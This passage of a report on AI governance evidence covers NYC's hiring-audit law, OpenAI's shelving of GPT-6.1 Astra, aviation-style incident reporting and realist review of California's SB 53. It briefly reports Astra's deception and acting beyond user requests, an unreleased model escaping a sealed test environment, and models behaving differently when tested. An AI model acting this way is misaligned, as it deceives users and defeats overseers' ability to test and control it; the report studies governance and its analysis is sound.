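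Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid, because the same clue can fall into different ones depending on what the researcher assumes. In one example, a suspect in a Sherlock Holmes story seems too timid to have committed a savage murder. That timidity clears the suspect if timid people never commit such murders, but it is only a straw in the wind if they seldom do. Analysts who state a likelihood ratio can debate the assumption directly instead of debating which category applies.

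Single tests that settle a question are rare in social science, as Collier notes, but several weaker ones can together come close.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post the audit results online, and tell applicants that the software will be used to help assess them.

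The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software has a very low ratio can comply in full by publishing it.

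A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes at a time (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven employers had posted both.

These very low figures do not show that most employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it carries enough weight in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer that posted nothing may have had no such software, may have decided that a human's opinion counted for more, or may have been hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there was a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

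The published audits barely help researchers tell whether the law pushed employers towards fairer software or employers published only flattering audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but researchers would expect mostly good scores in either case, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

Other evidence supports the explanation that employers publish selectively. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with two low scores before the students began their search. Employers also have a clear motive to withhold low scores, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published low score could help someone bring a much more expensive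 discrimination case.

Wright and colleagues therefore measured compliance, and could measure only the part that employers chose to make visible. One employer also told them that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This is strong evidence that the law changed at least one employer's behaviour, although it relies on the employer's own account. It doesn't show that discrimination fell, because the people who took over the screening may have been more biased than the software. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law reduces or increases discrimination.

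The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring software never reached the department.

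This second study provides evidence mainly about enforcement and some about compliance, but neither study measured harm. The 17 problems it reports are potential violations that nobody has yet confirmed. The 32 companies had all published something, so they were probably among the more diligent, and we can't tell from the Comptroller's count how many others should have published but didn't.

A supporter of audits could fairly say that New York has tested a barely enforced audit law, and that a properly enforced one might do better. The city may soon provide some evidence. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement. If many more employers post audits once fines become likely, this will suggest that a good part of the earlier failure to post them was non-compliance. If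 hardly any do, employers' claims that the law didn't apply to them will be more believable. Either result would only show something about compliance, and the city would need hiring data from before and after to learn anything about discrimination.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered the model's level of deception too high, and that the model was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back.

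People who want to know whether safety testing works will find this case attractive. A company tested a finished model, disliked the results and gave up a launch. But a launch can fall through for several reasons at once, and the same month offered at least four others:

- OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of the existing Astra model.
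- The political moment favoured caution. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, during a wider industry push to slow down, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.
- The company was already slowing down. In August it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from a sealed test environment, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes. On the same day it published OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which tied the pace of its work to new safeguards.
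- Waiting was relatively cheap. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the announcement, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out, so customers already had something new.

The claim that testing caused the decision has to pass two hoop tests. The decision-makers must have received the results before they decided, which dated records could confirm. The results must also have been clearly worse than those of models that OpenAI did release. If GPT-6 Astra had deceived its testers just as often and OpenAI had released it anyway, bad test results alone could not explain why OpenAI did not release its successor.

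A smoking gun would be a document showing that OpenAI had set a limit on deception before the tests, that staff were still preparing the October launch when the results came in, and that managers cancelled it because the model exceeded the limit. That would also weaken the computing-power explanation, since a company that lacked the computing power to launch would probably have stopped preparing earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment testing (checks on whether a model acts as its developers intend) among the steps for deploying models inside the company. This confirms that such tests are part of the process but doesn't show how often they change a decision.

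The company's own explanation is slightly stronger than straw-in-the-wind evidence. A company that shelved a product for lack of computing power would be tempted to cite safety instead. But OpenAI admitted that its model deceived people, which is embarrassing to volunteer, and it did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* had broken the story. Both facts are harder to explain if the safety concerns were just a cover story.

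Testing therefore probably played a real part, but it need not have been the only cause. The *2019 Addendum* to Collier's article emphasises that explanations can be compatible. The tests may have given OpenAI a reason to wait, while the recent launches made waiting easier. In that case, the same test results might not have stopped a launch in a month when OpenAI was losing customers to a rival.

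OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI bases its release decisions on test results, this model should have scored clearly better on the same tests for deception and overstepping. Outside assessors could check whether it did.

Even the smoking gun would show only that testing changed OpenAI's behaviour by keeping a model off the market. It would not show how much harm the model would have done if released. And since OpenAI ran the tests on its own model, the case provides little evidence about tests that a government requires of a reluctant company.

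### Adding cases together

Several weak case studies can together change a belief substantially, even if each changes it only a little. Suppose five case studies each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a governance tool. If they are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which would raise a starting probability of 0.30 that the tool works to about 0.76.

Independence here means that, once someone knows whether the tool works, the result of one case would not help them predict the result of another. The five cases are not independent if they all rely on the same source, such as one consultant's report. Four of them may then add nothing, and the probability rises only to about 0.39. Many real collections of cases fall between full independence and complete dependence. If the first case counts in full and each of the other four multiplies the odds by only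 1.1, the probability rises to about 0.48.

Press coverage of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how several reports of a case can rest on little independent evidence. Ray, Gangwar, Beaumont and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) all credit *The Wall Street Journal*'s report, and anything they add is mostly the company's statement. Together they should count as roughly one and a half sources, though a reader who saw all four might think the facts were well confirmed.

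The two studies of Local Law 144 also overlap. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by the American Civil Liberties Union and Cornell University, where Wright and colleagues recruited their students. The Comptroller's staff did their own checking, so their findings about the quality of the audits are new evidence, although their sample is not new.

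A shared bias is harder to spot than a shared source. Five AI developers could independently write honest accounts of how their safety frameworks led them to add a safeguard. But each would have the same reasons to remember the framework as important and to leave out the occasions when nobody consulted it. If an error in one account would probably appear in the others too, a sixth developer's account adds much less evidence than one interview with an engineer who has left.

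### How cases get chosen

The cases people hear about are seldom a fair sample. Suppose forty agencies adopt a checklist for buying AI systems, the checklist does nothing, and half of the agencies happen to have fewer problems the following year. A ministry that wants five success stories has twenty to choose from. It would have found five whether or not the checklist worked, so the five stories together have a likelihood ratio close to 1, however vivid they are.

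Success stories are even less informative when organisations adopt a tool in response to trouble. A company that brings in auditors after its worst year for incidents will probably have fewer the next year, because unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Without a similar company that did not bring in auditors, nobody can tell how much of the improvement the auditors caused. The documentary *Scared Straight!* made this mistake when it credited a prison visit with keeping delinquent teenagers out of trouble.

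Interested parties also influence which cases become public. The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra did, but a decision to release a model despite bad test results could easily stay inside the company. To judge how often testing stops a dangerous release, outsiders would need to know how many models failed their tests and how many of those were released anyway. They can't learn either number from one well-known refusal.

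Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing cases before they know the outcomes, for instance by following every company that adopts a framework in a given year. They can also look for failures. If neither is possible, they should at least report who chose the cases and how many there were to choose from.

A single case, even a hand-picked one, can refute a sweeping claim. If the testing explanation is right, the case of GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the view that no leading developer would ever hold back a finished model for safety reasons. Local Law 144 disproves the view that a legal duty to publish audits will at least reveal who is complying. Neither case shows what usually happens. But New York's experience gives legislators drafting an audit law a good reason to define clearly which software it covers, whatever the average effect of such laws may be.

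### When silence is evidence

Many arguments about AI governance depend on something that did not happen, such as a disaster, a complaint or a leak. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* uses an example from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. Someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has strong evidence that there is none, because the search would almost certainly have found it.

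A lack of reported problems is therefore informative to the extent that a problem would have been detected. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company had a serious failure last year, and then receives no report of one. If the regulator's monitoring catches 90 percent of serious failures and raises no false alarms, the probability drops to about 4 percent. If the monitoring catches only 10 percent, it drops to about 28 percent.

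New York's department made a weak argument of this kind when it told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance with Local Law 144. Complaints had indeed been very rare, but most applicants cannot know that software rejected them, and those who phoned the city would usually have been sent to the wrong place. If each call had a 25 percent chance of reaching the department, there would be a 32 percent chance that none of four callers got through. The department would need to know why there were so few complaints before treating the low number as reassuring, but according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined a recommendation to find out.

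A clean record also has to be long enough to show that a risk is low. If something is done *n* times, with the same independent risk *p* of failure each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest risk compatible with a clean record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For small risks, this is almost exactly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred releases without a disaster would show that the risk per release is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster.

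The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. By the rule of three, those 24 flights were compatible with a risk of up to about 12 percent per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent under the engineers' estimate and nearly 100 percent under the managers'. The likelihood ratio was only about 1.3, so the shuttle's record gave NASA almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

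NASA also had evidence of danger that was easy to overlook in its record of successful flights. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, and engineers had found heat damage to the seals after several of those flights. Because each flight had ended safely, some managers came to regard the damage as acceptable, although these flights had been near misses.

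On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the seals, and they discussed whether earlier seal damage was related to temperature. They looked mainly at flights with damage, saw that it had occurred in both warm and cool weather, and found no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the accident later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights with seals at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer had damage, compared with all four flights at 63 degrees or colder. Looking mainly at the damaged flights had hidden the link to temperature.

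The rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk. Challenger launched near freezing, in far colder weather than any earlier shuttle, so the 24 launches before it were poor evidence about its risk. AI releases are even less alike, because newer models can do things that older ones could not. A safe record with chatbots that answered one question at a time is poor evidence about agents that work unsupervised for a day. A lesser problem is that many models are revisions of earlier ones, so fifty releases amount to fewer than fifty independent trials.

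## Arguing from other industries and from history

When nobody has tried a governance tool on AI developers, its supporters usually point to an industry that already uses it. For example, they argue that AI developers should report near misses because pilots do and airliners rarely crash. A reviewer using GRADE would mark this evidence down heavily as indirect, but some analogies deserve much more weight than others.

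### The form of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from a source, which people know something about, and draws a conclusion about a target, which they know less about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual terms, which the philosopher Mary Hesse took up from John Maynard Keynes. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target. The case for AI incident reporting then looks roughly like this:

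| | Aviation (source) | AI development (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Complex systems fail in ways that designers did not foresee | AI systems do too |
| Positive analogy | Staff see failures that outsiders miss | Developers' staff do too |
| Negative analogy | Flights take place in a well-defined setting | People use AI in almost every setting |
| Neutral analogy | Minor events share causes with crashes | Minor failures may or may not share causes with catastrophes |
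| Conclusion | Confidential reporting makes flying safer | Confidential reporting would make AI safer |

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. These similarities are real, but they are weak evidence of life unless they help to produce it.

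Paul Bartha, another philosopher, therefore sets two conditions for a good analogy. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the source, and the target must have no critical difference, meaning one that would break this connection. Hesse required the connection to be causal. Bartha also allows other kinds, such as a mathematical proof, but the causal kind is what matters for policy. Bartha (2020) accepts that no universal formula can separate good analogies from bad ones, so people have to know the industries they are comparing.

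Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth testing, but policymakers who borrow a tool from another industry often skip the tests. In 1934, by contrast, a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, chemically similar to morphine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously known only from morphine. The pharmacologist guessed that the compound would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people confirmed this.

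### Lessons from nuclear history

Writers on AI governance especially often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations about AI. This rule tends to exclude researchers who examined the comparison and found nothing useful in it, so we can't tell from these 43 works how many researchers think the analogy is sound.

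Hatz sorts them into four problem areas:

- Early development. Some physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. The works disagree about how much this helped. One points to Soviet spying on the US bomb project and concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind.
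- International security. Several works borrow from Cold War deterrence. In one proposal, rival powers hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt.
- International institutions. Many works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most of them stress that software is much harder to inspect than uranium.
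- Domestic safety regulation. These works look mainly at nuclear power stations and other high-risk industries. They recommend, for example, that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit.

Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI has far more uses and changes faster, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even if the technologies differ, because it can provide concepts such as deterrence, help policymakers avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

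Useful concepts and ambitious proposals are welcome, but they are not evidence that a policy would work. The warnings are offered as evidence, so "it failed there, so it will fail here" has to meet Bartha's conditions like any other analogy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. One work in Hatz's review concludes that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Another attributes the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. With only one case, nobody can be sure which of these problems an AI agreement would most need to avoid.

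Hatz is right that differences can make a lesson more precise. Controlling uranium and plutonium limits the spread of nuclear weapons because every such weapon needs one or the other. Advanced AI also depends on a physical input, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and a trained model can be copied. The comparison therefore gives some support to using chip controls to limit who trains new models, but much less to using them to contain a model whose files have leaked.

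### A test for moving a policy

Cartwright warns about moving from "it worked there" to "it will work here." As a practical test, Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, ask whether the policy can play the same causal role in the new place, and whether its support factors, the other conditions it needs to work, are present there.

In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme gave poor mothers food, or money for food, and taught them how to use it. Their children became better nourished. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law usually controlled the family's food and hadn't received the teaching, so educating mothers could not improve children's nutrition in the same way.

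California's class-size reduction failed because the state lacked support factors. Smaller classes had raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California introduced them quickly and on a large scale. It then had to hire less experienced teachers and take classrooms from other activities.

Weinberger (2014), in *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of Cartwright and Hardie's book, writes the nutrition example as an equation:

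infant health = *a*₁ + *a*₂ × earlier health + *a*₃ × (support factors × mother's education) + *a*₄ × other causes

Each *a* is a number that would have to come from the data. The equation multiplies education by its support factors, so education has no effect when those are zero, for instance when the family has no food at all. In Bangladesh, the mother-in-law's education replaces the mother's in the equation.

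Weinberger points out that the test is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. If California has no spare teachers, its policy will probably fail. If it has some, but fewer per pupil than Tennessee, the test can't show how much smaller the benefit will be. It is also hard to know how generally to describe what worked. "Educate whoever controls the food" carries over to Bangladesh, but someone who had seen only Tamil Nadu might have chosen "educate whoever looks after the child", and that person may not control the food.

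### How aviation reporting works

In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The following spring, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme for reporting safety incidents. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that most aviation organisations opposed the programme because they distrusted the FAA, which could punish the people who reported.

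The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead, and the new system started in April 1976. NASA removed names before storing the reports, and the FAA agreed to waive penalties for most reported violations. The system's designers had expected 2,000 reports a year but received more than 5,000. NASA's analysts phoned some of the people who had filed reports for details, looked for patterns and sent out alerts. One alert led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet.

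The evidence that all this made flying safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. A favourable evaluation in 1979 relied heavily on the number and relevance of the reports and on the opinions of aviation groups. The chairman of the committee behind it was also president of a business aviation association whose members benefited from the waiver. The FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from the reports, but the FAA had its own reason to be critical, because the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years. Better aircraft, better navigation and many other changes have also made flying safer. Aviation therefore provides good evidence that a well-designed system gets people to report and sometimes gets hazards fixed, but much less evidence of how many accidents it prevents.

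### What AI development has and lacks

**Immunity for reporters.** A pilot who makes a mistake usually knows about it, decides whether to report it, and would personally face the penalty. In an AI company, an engineer may notice the failure, but managers and lawyers decide whether to report it, and the company bears most of the consequences. Immunity could therefore mean protecting the engineer from the company or the company from the regulator, and these might have very different effects.

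Companies also worry about harms that a regulator can't waive, such as damage to their reputation (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025) and exposure of their intellectual property (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). Protecting engineers looks easier. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that EU aviation law already combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of people who report, and suggests a similar approach for the EU AI Act.

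The immunity need not be broad. When the head of the FAA proposed ending the waiver in 1979, the president of the pilots' union said that nobody would provide detailed information any more. The two sides settled on a narrower waiver that covers only the person who reports. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the waiver now applies only if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the person has had a clean record for five years and reports within ten days. The system still receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. Some of the growth in reports must come from increased air traffic and online forms, but the narrower waiver clearly didn't destroy the system.

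Aviation incident reports went to NASA, which could not fine a pilot or suspend a licence. Under the EU AI Act, companies report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office, which also supervises those companies. California is closer to the aviation model because its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Attorney General handles penalties.

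Removing names would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. NASA's reports come from a huge number of people, and its early database also left out the airline and the type of aircraft. There are only about a dozen leading AI developers, so a few technical details could reveal which one had the incident, and removing those details might make the report useless.

Aviation also has independent investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. AI has no established equivalent, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases lack aviation's infrastructure for investigating incidents.

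Incident reporting assumes that many near misses precede each disaster and share its causes, as *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* explains. AI produces plenty of minor failures. Some, such as an agent deleting a file it had no permission to touch, probably share causes with much worse ones. But a chatbot getting a date wrong probably reveals little about whether it would help someone build a weapon.

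Current laws would collect few of the useful cases. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt, but it does not cover near misses in general. These laws mostly cover the AI equivalent of accidents. The FAA's waiver excludes accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with names attached. Legislators who cite NASA's system in support of such laws are therefore relying on a different kind of system.

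Pilots and airlines share an interest in safety because pilots are on board when something goes wrong and a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. A disaster that brought harsh new laws would also hurt all AI developers. But many everyday harms fall on people who are not their customers, such as job applicants whom software wrongly rejects. Safety information can also help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence from METR's report.

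AI development therefore has some of the conditions that make aviation reporting work, and governments could create more of them by choosing a neutral body to receive reports, protecting staff who report, and collecting near misses. The comparison supports these design choices more strongly than it supports the claim that reporting will reduce harm.

### What happened when hospitals copied aviation

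Hospitals have already tried to adopt incident reporting from aviation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists healthcare among the fields that incident monitoring has made safer, but the evidence for this looks thin. When *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* appeared, England's national system had collected over 4 million reports, compared with roughly 1.25 million in NASA's older aviation database. Yet the paper cites long-term studies that found little evidence of care becoming safer.

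The problem seems to be the support factors. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes low participation by doctors. *Sick Children Crying for Help* suggests that some reports on children's care may have been used to record a colleague's mistake, and says that hospitals lack the resources to learn properly from reports. Better reporting also makes hospitals look more dangerous, so the missing evidence doesn't prove that reporting failed. It does show that an AI reporting scheme could receive millions of reports without anyone knowing whether it had prevented any harm.

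### Drug licensing

Supporters of licensing often compare AI models with drugs. In the United States, a company generally has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. This requirement forces companies to produce evidence they would otherwise have much less reason to produce, and an AI licence could do the same.

The support factors that make drug trials informative are harder to find in AI. Patients take the same drug that researchers tested, doctors mostly prescribe it for known conditions, and a trial can measure whether patients recover. AI developers keep changing their models, people use them for purposes that nobody tested, and there is no agreed measure of whether a general-purpose model is safe. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

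The comparison works best for AI with a single purpose, such as software that looks for one disease in X-rays. For general-purpose models, it supports asking for evidence before release but gives little reason to think that a licensed model would be safe.

### Analogies that point the other way

Opponents of early AI regulation point to nuclear power. They argue that from the 1970s, US safety rules made reactors so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them and burned more coal. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution, so the rules may have caused many more deaths than they prevented. However, high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the rules caused.

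Genetically modified crops are another common example. Scientists announced golden rice, engineered to provide vitamin A, in 2000, but the Philippines did not approve it for commercial growing until 2021. Critics blame excessive caution for deaths and blindness among children who lacked the vitamin. Regulation probably caused some of the delay, but the first version also provided too little vitamin A, and breeders needed years to develop suitable local varieties.

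If the rules did harm in these cases, they did so by leaving people with something worse, either coal or a poor diet. How the lesson applies to AI therefore depends on what people would use while they waited. A long delay to software that detects cancer better than doctors do could lead to deaths. A one-month delay to a general-purpose model would usually do much less harm, because people could keep using the previous one. Incident reporting need not delay a release, so these examples are a much stronger argument against slow licensing than against reporting.

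People can draw opposite conclusions from the same industry. Supporters of strict AI rules see nuclear power as a model of careful risk management, while opponents see it as a warning because they also count deaths from the coal burned in its place. Others cite tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies cast doubt on evidence of harm. People who decide what to recommend before choosing which industry to cite and which outcome to count can justify almost any policy.

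An analogy can also determine which evidence people collect. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the light for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum theory later gave a different explanation. The AI Incident Database was modeled partly on aviation's database, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). A crash has a time, a place and a list of victims, but some AI harms are spread thinly over millions of users, and a database of separate incidents could easily miss them.

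### How to make analogies more honest

One remedy is to use several analogies. Agreement among them strengthens the case only to the extent that they are independent. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants all rely on trained staff who run dangerous equipment, so analogies to them might all be wrong about AI in the same way. Disagreement can be more informative. Airlines and hospitals both produced huge numbers of reports, but the hospitals struggled to act on them, which suggests that the capacity to follow up is an important support factor.

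An analyst arguing from history can choose a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, before looking at how they turned out. For example, they could take every compulsory incident-reporting scheme that rich countries have introduced since 1970 and count how many were followed by a fall in serious harm. This makes it harder to pick only the successes. But there may be very few suitable cases. If six out of ten schemes were followed by a fall, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 26 to 88 percent. Many of those falls might also have happened without the scheme. The result may also depend on how the class is defined, so the analyst should show whether other reasonable definitions change it.

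Supporters of a policy can also list in advance the differences that would make them abandon the analogy. Hardie and Cartwright suggest a "premortem", in which people imagine that the policy has failed and ask how. They don't claim much theoretical backing for it, but it encourages people to look for problems they would rather ignore.

Listing the differences is probably the most useful of these remedies for a government in a hurry, because it produces questions officials can investigate. For incident reporting, they could ask engineers in confidence whether they would feel safe reporting a failure. They could compare the causes of minor and serious incidents that developers have already recorded. They could also check whether the agency receiving the reports would have enough analysts to read them and enough authority to get problems fixed.

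## Realist review: how a policy works, for whom and where

Someone who wants to copy a policy needs to know which conditions it depends on, and a single success or failure rarely reveals them. Realist review is a way of combining many studies to identify those conditions. Reviewers ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why, and they accept almost any kind of study as evidence.

The method grew out of *Realistic Evaluation* (1997), a book by the sociologist Ray Pawson and the criminologist Nick Tilley on evaluating a single programme. *Realist review* (Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2005) extended the approach to whole bodies of research.

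### How a policy causes anything

Trials rest on what Pawson and colleagues call the successionist view of causation, in which it is enough to observe that the effect follows the cause. They consider this inadequate for most policies, because a policy works only through what people decide to do about it, and people decide differently in different places. Realists prefer the generative view, in which researchers must also know what connects the cause to the effect and when that connection holds.

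Realists describe this with three terms. The mechanism is the way people reason and respond when a policy gives them new resources, information or incentives. The context is the set of conditions that determine whether they respond that way, much like Cartwright's support factors. The outcome is the result, intended or not. Together, the three form a "context-mechanism-outcome (CMO) configuration". For example, a training course may reduce unemployment (outcome) by giving people skills (mechanism) if local employers are short of those skills (context), but the same course will do little in a town with no jobs.

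A policy can work through several mechanisms. Pawson and Tilley discuss security cameras in car parks, which can't physically stop a thief. They might help police catch thieves, remind drivers to lock their cars, or make people feel safe enough to use the car park more, so that there are more witnesses. The last mechanism can't do much in a commuter car park that fills at nine and empties at five, because working hours already determine who is there. An average effect across all car parks would hide this difference between them.

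A policy's programme theory is the account of how it is supposed to work, whether or not anybody has written it down. Realist reviewers study and test these theories.

### The five steps

1. **Clarify the scope.** Reviewers agree on a question with whoever commissioned the review. They then collect theories about how the policy should work and why it might fail, from officials, critics and earlier research. There are always too many, so they choose a few to test.
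2. **Search for evidence.** The search is purposive, meaning that reviewers look for studies that bear on the chosen theories and stop when new ones add nothing. They may look in other fields and often follow references from one paper to the next. In one review by a member of the team, 52 percent of the empirical studies came from following references and 35 percent from database searches.
3. **Appraise it.** Reviewers ask whether a study addresses the theory they are testing (relevance) and whether the particular finding they want to use has enough support (rigour). They reject the evidence hierarchies used in medicine.
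4. **Synthesise it.** Reviewers revise the theory to fit the evidence, and treat conflicting results as clues about context. Pawson and colleagues want the conclusions to be conditional, for example that a policy will probably succeed in one kind of setting and fail in another.
5. **Put it to use.** Reviewers discuss their draft recommendations with the people who would carry them out. The same review might lead one town to expand a programme, another to change it and a third to drop it.

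These steps overlap in practice. Reviewers may discover halfway through that a theory they overlooked matters more than the ones they chose, and search again.

### Publishing hospitals' results

Pawson and colleagues illustrate realist review with a policy of publishing how well hospitals and surgeons perform. The policy's programme theory has four steps, and each can fail.

| Link | What should happen | How it can fail |
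|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Ratings correctly identify poor performers | A hospital looks bad because it treats sicker patients and the ratings don't adjust for this |
| Disclosure | The public receives clear, accurate information | The published version oversimplifies or exaggerates |
| Sanction | People put pressure on poor performers | People ignore the ratings, or panic |
| Response | Poor performers improve | They dispute, ignore or discredit the ratings |

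A chain like this can easily fail even if every link is fairly strong. If each of the four links had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only 41 percent of the time.

The sanction link could work in at least four ways. Regulators could supervise poor performers more closely, patients could choose other hospitals, the organisations that pay for care could buy it elsewhere, or bad publicity could shame hospitals into improving. How a government should design the policy depends on which theory is right. For instance, patients need simple ratings, while regulators can use detailed ones. Pawson and colleagues note that a review might find none of the four at work, because the public is mostly indifferent.

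Three other theories explain how those involved might defeat the policy:

- **Resistance.** Doctors' professional bodies challenge the ratings as invalid, and if they succeed, every later link weakens.
- **Media framing.** Officials want poor performers to improve and regain their standing, but journalists tell a story of shame and failure, and that is the story people hear.
- **Gaming.** Hospitals put on a good show on inspection day, or neglect whatever nobody measures. The ratings improve but care may not.

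This sets out what to test. Pawson and colleagues use it to explain their method and do not report whether publishing results improves care.

### California's law as a chain of links

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it adopts key elements of a report by a state working group of experts. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the law's compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must:

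- write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
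- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

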